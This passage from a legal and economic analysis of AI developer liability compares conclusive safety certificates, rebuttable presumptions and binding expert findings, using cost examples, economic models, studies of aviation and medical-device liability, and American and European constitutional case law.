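If the certificate is conclusive, the developer pays no damages whether or not it has the monitoring. It therefore doesn't spend the $0.8 million on monitoring, and society loses the net benefit of $0.2 million a year.

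Suppose there is no certificate, and courts always catch careless developers but also wrongly blame careful ones for half of their accidents. Without the monitoring, the developer expects to pay $2 million a year in damages. With it, the developer pays $0.8 million for the monitoring and expects to pay $0.5 million in damages, or $1.3 million in total, so it buys the monitoring. But it may also spend up to $0.5 million more on measures that impress juries but don't prevent accidents, such as a second audit of the same tests.

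The loss to society consists of useless measures and legal fees, not damages, because the victim receives what the developer pays. The table shows how often courts would have to blame careful developers before a conclusive certificate became the better rule.

| Cost of the missing precaution | Net benefit lost with the certificate | Break-even error rate if each dollar of wrongful damages wastes $1 | If it wastes 50 cents |
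|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 million | $0.1 million | 10% of accidents | 20% |
| $0.8 million | $0.2 million | 20% | 40% |
| $0.6 million | $0.4 million | 40% | 80% |
| $0.3 million | $0.7 million | 70% | Never |

The malpractice study by Studdert and colleagues gives roughly realistic values. Patients received money in about 27% of the claims in which reviewers found no error, and overhead cost 54 cents per dollar of compensation. At that error rate, the certificate in the second row would be better only if each dollar of wrongful damages wasted more than 74 cents, so the two rules would be close. In the third row, ordinary liability would be clearly better.

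Courts can also err by clearing careless developers. If they did so in more than 35% of accidents, the developer would expect to pay less than $1.3 million without monitoring, so it would not buy monitoring. Ordinary liability would then lead to the same $0.2 million loss as the certificate.

### The rules in between

Suppose a rebuttable presumption cuts wrongful blame from 50% of accidents to 10%, but also lets careless developers escape liability in 40%. The developer expects to pay $1.2 million without the monitoring and $0.9 million with it, including its cost, so it still buys the monitoring. It also has much less reason to waste money on impressing juries, so this presumption does better than either extreme.

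The advantage disappears if careless developers escape liability more than 55% of the time. Proof of ordinary carelessness does not rebut the presumption in Ohio's HB 628, so the bill would affect safety spending much as a conclusive certificate does.

A binding finding against a developer gives it a stronger reason to buy monitoring before an accident. Once a regulator has ruled that operating without monitoring is careless, the developer can't hope that a jury will disagree. A panel that settles technical facts can make courts less likely to hold careful developers liable or let careless ones escape liability, provided it is more accurate than the experts each side would hire. Excluding investigators' conclusions from evidence makes lawsuits more expensive, which probably helps careless developers escape liability.

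### Why a good minimum is a poor maximum

The standard comparison of lawsuits and safety regulation is the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). Shavell identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know more about their AI models than regulators do, which favors liability. Ability to pay and the likelihood of lawsuits favor regulation, at least for disasters that could bankrupt a developer or harm that victims can't trace to a model.

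A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts most of this into a formula. A company spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. If an accident would cause harm *h*, the best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*. But a company with assets *y* that faces a lawsuit with probability *q* minimizes *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*. If the harm is $40 billion, the company has $10 billion, and victims sue half the time, the company acts as though the harm were $5 billion.

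A regulator can order the company to do more. But in Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell which companies are the most dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

Shavell finds it best to combine regulation and liability unless the threat of lawsuits is very weak or already works perfectly. Regulation makes every company take a minimum level of care, and liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. The minimum should be lower than it would be without liability, because a high minimum makes the safest companies waste money.

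A standard that works well as a minimum is therefore too low to be a developer's entire duty. If a legislature wrote certification rules expecting courts to sometimes demand more, and later made the certificate conclusive, the most dangerous developers would do only the minimum. To prevent this, the legislature would have to make the rules stricter, which would force developers of low-risk agents to buy precautions they don't need.

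Courts also have a cost advantage over regulators, as Shavell showed in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). A regulator usually checks companies whether or not they have caused harm, while a court examines only those that have. Suppose 100 developers each have a 1% yearly chance of an accident, and society can spend $10 million a year examining them. Annual audits could cost $100,000 each, whereas a court could spend the full $10 million on the one accident expected in an average year. An examination after an accident can therefore be far more detailed, although hindsight may bias it.

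### When developers can't predict what courts will require

Shavell's formula leaves out the possibility that courts misjudge how much care was enough. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) found that a little uncertainty about what standard of care a court will apply makes companies spend too much on precautions, while a lot makes them spend too little.

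A developer that already spends the right amount on safety might have an expected harm of $20 million a year and a 50% chance of losing in court after an accident. Another $1 million of precautions would prevent exactly $1 million of expected harm. The developer would save only half of that, $0.5 million, in damages, but it would also become less likely to lose in court.

- If the legal standard is fairly predictable, the extra spending might cut the chance of losing by five percentage points, which is worth another $1 million. The developer gains $1.5 million for $1 million, so it spends too much.
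- If the standard is very unpredictable, the same spending might cut the chance by only one point, worth $0.2 million. The developer gains $0.7 million for $1 million, so it spends too little.

A compulsory minimum standard helps when developers would otherwise spend too little on safety. Developers know that a court won't require less than the regulation does, so they expect courts to demand more on average, and they spend more. If they would already overspend, a minimum makes the overspending worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, added a mild assumption that the argument needed.

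In a 1987 draft, Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty, because nobody yet knew what courts would expect of it. Courts' expectations for AI agents are similarly uncertain today. Their model therefore supports a compulsory minimum alongside ordinary negligence claims. It does not support a conclusive certificate, because it assumes that companies that meet the minimum can still lose in court. It also implies that the minimum should be lower than the ideal level of care, as Shavell found for different reasons. If courts decide many AI cases and the standard becomes predictable, developers may start to overspend on safety, and the case for reducing their liability will be stronger.

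### When full protection makes sense

The best economic argument for a conclusive certificate is that court errors can keep useful products off the market. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) models companies whose products are either safe or unsafe. Precautions are worth buying only for unsafe products. After an accident, a court can see whether a company took precautions but may misjudge whether it needed them. A company with a safe product may therefore have to pay damages for omitting a useless precaution, and this risk keeps some of these companies out of the market.

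Society loses from this only if those companies would have created benefits they could not charge for. If companies captured all the benefits of their products, making them pay for all the harm they caused would give them the right incentives without any regulator. Otherwise, a regulator can help by classifying products in advance, so courts can reduce damages for those the regulator considers safe.

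Schwartzstein and Shleifer would let a regulator's approval end a claim only if the product is worth having even when its maker carelessly omits needed precautions, because regulators will sometimes mistake unsafe products for safe ones. If they never made that mistake, approval should always end the claim. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that vaccines and treatments for terminally ill patients might qualify, but not neglected airplane maintenance. In other cases, approval should reduce damages without eliminating them, and they conclude that full protection should be rare.

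In the monitoring example, the expected harm without the precaution is $2 million a year. To pass the test, the agent would have to be worth more than that to society after its other costs. A widely used agent might easily be worth that much, but the test would be much harder to pass for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

Two conditions must hold in addition to this test. Fear of lawsuits must be keeping good products off the market, and the regulator must classify products well enough to improve on what courts would do alone. Frontier AI shows little sign of meeting the first condition, since companies are investing tens of billions of dollars under ordinary liability law. The second is also doubtful while evaluators struggle to measure what models will do.

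The paper also gives some support to treating expert findings as evidence. If a regulator is no more accurate before an accident than a court would be afterward, its information may be at least as useful at trial, for example as expert testimony.

### Harm beyond what a developer can pay

In the monitoring example, the developer can pay $100 million. Suppose instead that the harm would be $10 billion, the developer has $1 billion, and a $50 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of harm from 2% to 1%. The precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm. But without it, the developer expects to pay at most $20 million in damages, 2% of its $1 billion, so it won't buy the precaution even if courts never err.

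A conclusive certificate does less damage to incentives here, because the threat of lawsuits was already too weak. Its effect depends on whether it requires the precaution. Illinois's SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for disasters on this scale while letting them write their own safety protocols, so neither the courts nor an outside standard would have made them take enough precautions.

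A limit on damages has much the same effect as limited assets. In the original example, even with perfectly accurate courts, the developer would not buy the $0.8 million monitoring if a statute capped its liability below $40 million. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear operators' liability for radiological accidents. The paper suggests that similar caps could persuade AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, but acknowledges that a cap does not limit the harm itself.

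Money also can't fully compensate someone for death or serious injury. According to *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, it may be best in such cases to combine regulation with liability, at least where potential victims can affect their exposure to the risk.

Insurance can help with losses that exceed a developer's assets, but its effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can verify the monitoring and lowers the premium by more than $0.8 million, the developer will buy the monitoring. If the premium is the same either way, insurance removes the incentive to buy it. A reliable audit is therefore useful to an insurer however much weight courts give it, but a conclusive certificate would leave the insurer with no damages to cover and so no reason to investigate further.

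### Voluntary certificates and lenient auditors

When certification is voluntary, a developer compares the price of a certificate with the liability it avoids. Under ordinary liability, the developer in the example expects to spend $1.3 million a year on monitoring and wrongful damages. A conclusive certificate would save all of that. A certificate that counted only as evidence, and cut wrongful blame from 50% of accidents to 30%, would save $0.2 million. The presumption described earlier would save $0.4 million. If an audit cost $0.5 million, only the conclusive certificate would persuade this developer to get certified.

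A modest reward might be enough to persuade larger developers, whose safety matters most, to pay for an audit. If the potential harm were $1 billion instead of $100 million, the same reduction in wrongful blame would be worth $2 million a year, and the developer would pay for the audit even though it counted only as evidence.

A voluntary scheme can also hurt developers that don't join. Morse warns in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* that people may treat conduct outside a safe harbor as illegal even when the law doesn't say so, especially if intermediaries apply the rules. For example, a hospital's insurer might refuse to cover agents without a certificate, which would exclude a small developer that was careful but couldn't afford an audit.

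Developers that do join may look for a lenient auditor, who can charge more when the law gives a certificate more weight. Suppose one auditor requires the monitoring and another doesn't. If a certificate from either auditor is conclusive, the lenient auditor can charge almost $0.8 million more than the other and still be the cheaper choice. If the certificate is only evidence, choosing the lenient auditor exposes the developer to $2 million of expected damages, provided the jury can see what the auditor missed.

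Revoking lax auditors' licenses, as Ball suggests, might reduce this advantage. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would remove the developer's choice of auditor.

### What happened when liability fell

The best-known study of reduced liability concerns small airplanes. In 1994 Congress exempted manufacturers from most product liability claims over planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared older and younger planes before and after the law and estimated that the exemption reduced the chance of an accident by about 11%. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives the published version's estimate as 13.6%.

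Accidents fell because pilots and owners became more careful once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. They flew much less at night, filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often. Helland and Tabarrok found a similar drop in accidents when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the law passed. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes also suggested a decline, but it was not statistically significant.

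The study holds the manufacturers' safety spending constant, because they had built the planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. An AI developer can still cut its spending on a model after release, so the result does not mean that protecting AI developers would make AI safer. The study is more relevant to the company that rents an agent. Unlike the patient in the hospital case, that company controls the agent's permissions, and it might restrict them more carefully if it could not pass its losses to the developer.

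Another study of small planes supports the argument that liability can discourage useful activity. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Something similar could happen if lawsuits delayed a safer AI model and customers kept using its predecessor. But a new model may also be more dangerous than the old one because it is more capable.

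Medical devices provide evidence about companies that can still change what they sell. Gentry and McMichael found in *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) that after *Riegel* protected devices with premarket approval from many state claims, approvals rose in high-risk categories relative to low-risk ones. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, which is consistent with liability shifting to them from manufacturers. AI developers might similarly release more high-risk products if approval barred claims against them, and hospitals might become more cautious about using those products. The count of approvals doesn't show whether the additional devices were valuable ones that lawsuits had held back or ones that were too dangerous.

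Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law could provide a closer test of voluntary AI certification, because it rewards businesses for following a recognized security framework. Researchers could compare security spending and data breaches in Ohio with those in similar states before and after the law. They would have to account for companies with better monitoring discovering more breaches. They would still learn little about conclusive certificates, because an Ohio business has to prove in court that it followed the framework.

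## What constitutions allow a legislature to make binding

Courts can strike down a liability rule even if it gives developers good reasons to spend on safety. American constitutions protect juries, the independence of judges and people's access to the courts, and they limit how much power a legislature can give to private bodies. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent court. A legislature faces several constitutional problems if it makes an expert body's finding binding, but almost none if it lets courts admit the finding as ordinary evidence.

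### Which jury guarantee applies

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" worth more than $20, which include suits for negligence. The amendment binds federal courts but not state courts, where most injury claims begin. Almost all state constitutions have their own civil jury guarantees, which state supreme courts interpret differently.

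The hospital patient's case could end up in state or federal court. If the patient sues in their home state's court, a developer from another state can usually move the case to federal court when more than $75,000 is at stake. The Seventh Amendment then applies, although state law still defines negligence.

Moving a case to federal court could also change which of a state's rules on expert findings apply. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 302, a federal court gives a state's presumption its usual effect when the claim comes from state law, so Ohio's presumption would still apply. California's clause on the relevance of audits might not, because federal courts mostly use their own rules of evidence. A state law that excluded investigators' conclusions might also not apply for the same reason, unless the court treated it as a privilege.

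### Agency fines after *Jarkesy* and *AT&T*

The modern law on agencies and juries starts with the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused investment adviser George Jarkesy and his firm of misleading investors. It tried the case itself, without a jury, and fined them $300,000. The Court held, six to three, that they had a right to a jury because the SEC sought to punish them with a fine for conduct that closely resembled common-law fraud.

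The government had relied on the public-rights exception, which lets Congress assign some disputes to agencies without a jury. Examples include customs duties, immigration and public benefits. The Court refused to extend the exception to a claim that resembles a traditional lawsuit, even when a modern statute creates the claim and the government brings it. A negligence suit by an injured patient is clearly a traditional lawsuit, so Congress could not simply send it to an AI agency for a final decision.

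*Jarkesy* left room for penalties under purely technical rules. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court had allowed an agency to fine employers under a workplace safety statute. The rules in that case read like a building code, setting the slope of trench walls at 63 degrees in one kind of gravel and 26 degrees in one kind of sand. A federal rule that every AI agent must log its commands would be similarly technical. A fine for failing to take reasonable care would look much more like negligence. Even fines under technical rules are not entirely safe from challenge, because the Court declined in *Jarkesy* to say whether its other decisions had already undermined *Atlas Roofing*.

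Two years later, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a different system of fines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to take reasonable steps to protect customers' location data. According to news reports, a Missouri sheriff had obtained such data by uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant. The FCC decided both cases on written submissions.

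The Court ruled eight to one for the FCC because the agency's orders don't oblige anyone to pay. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and it must then prove the whole case to a jury, "as if the Commission never found any facts at all." Justice Clarence Thomas agreed about the jury right but would have refunded the carriers, who had paid believing they had to.

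The ruling is a problem for the view that findings against a developer should bind the court. The FCC's system is constitutional because its findings are not binding, so an AI regulator that copied it could not give the hospital patient a binding finding just by issuing an order. The patient would have to wait for the Justice Department to sue and win. That would produce a court judgment, which other claimants could use as the shareholders did in *Parklane*.

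Companies can prevent this by paying early. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more of them may now refuse to pay and wait for a trial, because the Court has made clear that the orders are not binding. It also notes that the Justice Department may decline to bring some of these cases.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether findings from an agency hearing without a jury can still bind a company in a later damages suit. *Parklane* allowed a judge's findings to bind the company even though it could otherwise have had a jury decide those issues in the shareholders' suit, and the Court relied on that reasoning in *B&B Hardware*. Both cases predate *Jarkesy*, and a developer would argue that if an agency cannot fine it without a jury, the agency should not be able to settle its liability for damages without one either. The argument has some force because,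 in the earlier example of a €20 million fine, the binding finding cost the developer another €60 million in damages.

Congress could avoid the problem by letting the developer choose between an agency hearing and a federal court with a jury. The Congressional Research Service calls this a "waiver" model and thinks *AT&T* gives it some support. A developer that chose the hearing would give up its right to a jury, and a statute could then make the result binding in later lawsuits.

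### Presumptions that leave the last word to the jury

A rebuttable presumption is much easier to defend. In *AT&T* the Court relied on *Meeker v. Lehigh Valley Railroad* (1915), in which a coal shipper complained about unreasonable freight charges. A federal commission could investigate and order the railroad to pay damages, but to enforce the order the shipper had to win a jury trial, where the commission's report was prima facie evidence. The Court upheld the arrangement because the railroad could still contest every issue.

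This is close to the patient's situation, since a private claimant was using an agency's finding against a company. *Ex parte Peterson* (1920) extended the idea to a court-appointed expert, an auditor who reported on disputed coal deliveries. The auditor's report was again prima facie evidence that the jury could reject. A legislature could therefore have the jury start from a technical panel's estimate of the yearly risk, as long as both sides could challenge it.

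A presumption must also follow reasonably from the facts that trigger it. In *Western & Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson* (1929), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia rule that presumed a railroad was negligent whenever its trains injured someone. A collision alone is weak evidence of who was at fault, and the rule had the jury weigh the presumption against the railroad's evidence. Courts have since become more lenient, but a patient could make a similar argument against a presumption based on an audit that never examined the agent's permissions. Ohio's HB 628 largely avoids this problem because its presumption covers only risks that the IVO verified.

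HB 628 is harder to defend under *Meeker*. The railroad in that case could rebut the commission's report with any persuasive evidence, but a patient under the Ohio bill could not rebut the presumption by proving ordinary carelessness. The bill's supporters would therefore do better to describe it as changing what counts as negligence than as a rule about proof.

### Ending a claim and dictating its facts

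Legislatures have wide power to change or abolish injury claims. In *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917), the Supreme Court upheld a law that replaced injured workers' negligence suits with fixed compensation, reasoning that nobody has a vested right to keep the common law as it is. In 1978, the Court upheld the cap on nuclear operators' liability. Congress can also displace state claims altogether, as it did for the catheter in *Riegel*, leaving nothing for a jury to decide.

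Some state constitutions are stricter. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Kluger v. White* (1973) that the legislature cannot abolish an established injury claim unless it provides a reasonable alternative or shows an overpowering public need that it can meet in no other way. A law like Michigan's former immunity for drug makers, which gave patients nothing in return, would be hard to defend under that test.

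Keeping the claim but telling the court what the facts are is a different matter. The Ohio Supreme Court made this distinction in *Arbino v. Johnson & Johnson* (2007), which upheld limits on damages for pain and suffering. It held that a legislature can alter the legal consequences of a verdict as long as no other body's findings replace the jury's. Georgia's Supreme Court struck down a similar limit in malpractice cases in 2010, because it thought the right to a jury trial included having the jury set the full amount of damages.

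A drafter could protect certified developers in either of two ways:

- "A developer with a valid certificate is not liable unless it acted recklessly." The jury decides whether the certificate was valid and whether the developer was reckless.
- "The court shall find that a developer with a valid certificate took reasonable care." Negligence law stays the same, but the certifier replaces the jury on breach.

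The hospital patient probably loses under both versions, but the first is much easier to defend under a jury guarantee because it changes the law instead of deciding the facts. HB 628 resembles the first version and would probably satisfy *Arbino*, though a patient could still invoke the Ohio constitution's separate guarantee of a remedy for injuries.

This distinction causes the most trouble for the view that experts should settle technical facts. Fixing the yearly risk at 1% and leaving the rest to the jury keeps the negligence suit but takes a disputed fact away from the jury. The courts warned against exactly this in *Arbino* and *Peterson*, though it sounds more moderate than ending the claim. Unless the parties agree, legislators who favor this view should go no further than making the panel's findings prima facie evidence.

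A legislature can abolish a claim more easily than it can bind the jury on one part of it. This has some justification, though it may seem perverse. Legislators who abolish a claim have to do it openly, and voters can hold them responsible, while a rule about certificates may look like a technical detail.

### Agency fact-finding in private disputes

Even where there is no right to a jury, the US Constitution gives the judicial power of the United States to federal courts. According to the Federal Judicial Center, critics in the early 20th century objected that agencies were taking over this power when they decided disputes between private parties.

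In *Crowell v. Benson* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court largely accepted the agencies' role. Under a 1927 statute, employers had to compensate injured maritime workers regardless of fault, and a federal official decided the claims. The official awarded compensation to Knudsen, but his alleged employer, Charles Benson, denied that Knudsen was working for him at the time of the injury.

The Court distinguished disputes with the government from cases of "private right", meaning the liability of one individual to another. Knudsen's claim was private, yet the Court allowed the official's findings to be final, if evidence supported them, on ordinary facts such as how the injury happened and how serious it was. But courts had to decide for themselves the facts on which Congress's constitutional power depended, including whether the accident happened on navigable waters.

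*Crowell* is the best precedent for binding technical findings in a private dispute, but a limited one. The case fell under admiralty law, which has no jury right, and the statute had replaced negligence with a new no-fault claim. It therefore supports a federal compensation program for AI injuries better than it supports a negligence trial in which an agency's findings are binding. *Jarkesy* supports the same conclusion, because the Court said that Congress cannot withdraw a common-law suit from the courts.

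Consent can also help an agency's authority survive a constitutional challenge. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor* (1986), a customer took a complaint against his broker to a federal agency, and the broker responded with a claim for money the customer owed. The customer lost and then objected that only a court could decide the broker's claim. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because he had chosen the agency himself. These federal limits don't apply when a state assigns work to its own agencies, but state constitutions also divide power between legislatures and courts.

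### Compulsory panels and access to the courts

A law that makes patients wait for an expert opinion before suing can be unconstitutional even if the opinion binds nobody. In 2017, Kentucky passed a law that sent nearly all malpractice claims to a medical review panel before the patient could sue. If the panel had not finished after nine months, the patient could go to court. *Kentucky High Court Finds Medical Malpractice Review Panels Unconstitutional* (Insurance Journal, 2019) explains that a later jury could hear the panel's opinion but did not have to follow it.

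Ezra Claycomb, a child with severe brain damage and cerebral palsy, challenged the law through his mother. Kentucky's constitution requires courts to be open and guarantees everyone a remedy for an injury "without sale, denial or delay." In *Commonwealth, Cabinet for Health & Family Services, ex rel. Meier v. Claycomb* (2018), four of the seven Kentucky Supreme Court justices held that, under this provision, the legislature could not impose any compulsory delay on a common-law injury claim, however reasonable.

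The other three justices also voted to strike down the law, but not for that reason. Justice Michelle Keller warned that nobody could foresee the effects of a ban on all delay, and thought "due course of law" might leave room for sensible procedures. Doctors' groups had defended the panels as a way to screen out weak claims. The American Medical Association's *Top Kentucky court strikes down law on medical review panels* quotes the Kentucky Medical Association as "extremely disappointed" with the ruling.

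Most state courts have upheld such panels, as the Kentucky majority acknowledged. The opinion surveys other states' law:

| State | Position on compulsory panels |
|---|---|
| Indiana, Maine, Montana | Courts allow reasonable delay |
| Louisiana, Delaware | The constitution itself forbids only "unreasonable" delay |
| Nebraska | Upheld, because the claimant can skip the panel |
| Missouri, New Mexico | Courts struck down all or part of the law |
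| Wyoming | The court struck down the law, and the state then amended its constitution to allow panels |

A court that has upheld a panel law can still strike it down later if the law works badly in practice. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court had upheld a system of compulsory malpractice arbitration, but in *Mattos v. Thompson* (1980) it struck down the system's central provision because of the backlog of cases.

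In the hospital case, the strict reading would not affect the auditor's March report, which existed before anyone was hurt, but it would affect a state law that made patients wait for a panel to investigate the break-in. The C8 panel could make residents wait for years only because they had agreed to it.

*Claycomb* protects only common-law claims, so Kentucky could still create a new statutory claim for AI injuries and send it to a panel first. Claimants can also voluntarily give up immediate access to court, but Kentucky's law let them bypass the panel only if the other side agreed, which the court thought put their "backs against the wall." Congress has more freedom because the US Constitution has no clause like Kentucky's, and it already requires people with vaccine injuries to go through a federal program before they sue.

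### When the expert is a private body

An IVO is a private organization, so a law that gives its certificates legal force faces a further objection. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers and miners' representatives jointly set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court objected to giving some companies power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a revised law under which industry boards proposed prices and a government commission decided on them.

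The Supreme Court applied the same approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund that pays for phone and internet service for groups such as poor and rural households. CNA's *US Supreme Court backs FCC in clash with wireless carriers over fines* values the program at several billion dollars. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the charge that phone companies pay. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3. It held that the company could give advice and do calculations because the FCC kept the final say.

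A federal statute that made an IVO's certificate conclusive would be closer to *Carter Coal*, unless a public official reviewed each certificate and could reject it. Licensing the IVO might not be enough, because it controls who makes the decision but provides no check on the decision itself. Approval by an official who never read the test results would formally meet the review requirement but do little to serve its purpose.

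Ohio's bill would have to satisfy the state constitution instead, and states vary widely. The Texas Supreme Court set out one of the most detailed tests in a 1997 case about a private foundation that charged cotton growers for boll weevil eradication. The court considers, among other things, whether a public body can review the private body's decisions, whether the people affected have a voice in them, and whether the private body has a financial interest. An Ohio-style IVO would do badly on all three. The attorney general can reject changes to its methods or revoke its license but does not approve individual verifications, injured patients have no say, and the developer pays it.

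Defenders of IVOs can reasonably reply that private judgments often have legal consequences, and that a legislature that sets the conditions for protection has arguably made the important choice itself. In a voluntary scheme, the IVO also cannot order companies to do anything. But the certificate would defeat the claim of the patient, who did not volunteer for the scheme.

Illinois's SB 3444 has no IVO but raises a related problem, because one of its shortcuts to immunity depends on requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act. If European officials weakened those requirements, they would also weaken the conditions for immunity in Illinois. Some state courts object to laws that adopt an outside body's future standards.

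### The European right to a court

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair hearing of disputes over their civil rights before an independent and impartial tribunal. A regulator or disciplinary board that is not independent enough to count as a tribunal may decide first, but a court with "full jurisdiction" must then be able to review its decision. Full jurisdiction means, in principle, the power to examine all the relevant questions of fact and law. Like the American jury guarantees, Article 6 protects people's ability to have a court decide the claims that national law gives them, but it does not generally require a country to create a particular claim.

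In *Terra Woningen v. Netherlands* (1996), a landlord and a tenant disagreed about rent for a home on polluted land. The Dutch court treated the provincial authorities' decision that the soil needed cleaning as proof of a serious danger, without independently examining the danger. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the Dutch court had given up its power to decide a crucial fact. A court that had to accept an auditor's 1% estimate would be in much the same position.

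A court can violate Article 6 by relying on an expert report, even if it is free to reject the report. In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), parents sued a hospital after their daughter died following a series of operations. A court-appointed expert interviewed hospital staff without telling the parents, so they could not question the witnesses, and the report cleared the hospital. The European Court of Human Rights held that the hearing was unfair. The expert had answered practically the same question the judges had to decide, in a field the judges did not know, so the parents needed a chance to take part before the report was finished.

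Courts can do less fact-finding when the first decision-maker used a careful procedure. In *Bryan v. United Kingdom* (1995), a planning inspector held a hearing about two buildings and made findings that the High Court could overturn only on limited grounds. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this limited review because the field was specialized and the inspector had followed a procedure much like a court's. Limited review might also be enough for the findings of an AI regulator that held proper hearings, but it would not be enough for those of an auditor who heard only from the developer.

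The EU's courts apply an equivalent guarantee in Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The leading case on binding findings is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Europese Gemeenschap v Otis NV and Others* (2012). In 2007 the European Commission fined four elevator manufacturers more than €990 million for dividing up contracts and fixing prices. It then sued them in Brussels for about €7 million on behalf of the EU, which had bought elevators for its buildings. The Belgian court could not question the Commission's finding of a cartel, so the companies complained that the Commission was acting as a judge in its own case.

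The Court of Justice accepted that a tribunal must be able to consider every relevant question of fact and law. It found that this requirement was met because the companies could challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts, and had done so. Those courts can check the evidence, annul the decision and change the fine. The Belgian court also remained free to decide whether the cartel had caused the EU any loss.

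*Otis* therefore supports binding findings against a developer, provided the developer can have independent judges review both the facts and the law. It does not support binding findings in a developer's favor, because a patient injured in June could not have contested an approval granted in March. A private certificate differs even more from the situation in *Otis*, because no court reviews it before it takes effect.

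### Designs that reduce the legal risk

Consent solves most of these problems, but it is mainly an option for people who already deal with the developer. The company that rents the agent could agree in its contract to accept a panel's findings. The hospital patient has no contract with the developer and could agree only after the injury, so most statutes need another safeguard.

| Rule | Main legal obstacle | Design that reduces it |
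|---|---|---|
| Expert findings are evidence only | Very little, unless patients must wait for a panel before suing | Let the patient sue at once or skip the panel |
| Certification creates a presumption | The jury guarantee, if proof of carelessness cannot rebut it, and limits on private power | Allow any persuasive evidence in rebuttal, and have a public body review certificates |
| Findings against a developer are binding | The developer's right to a jury or, in Europe, to full review by a court | Offer the developer a jury before the finding becomes final or, in Europe, an appeal on both facts and law |
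| Experts settle technical facts | The jury's role in finding facts and, in Europe, the court's duty to examine them | Get both sides' consent, or make the findings prima facie evidence |
| Expert approval ends the claim | State guarantees of a remedy, and limits on private power | Abolish the claim openly, compensate victims from a fund, and leave approval to a public body |
| Courts exclude investigators' conclusions | Little in the US, but in Europe each side needs a fair chance to prove its case | Give both sides the factual records and access to witnesses |
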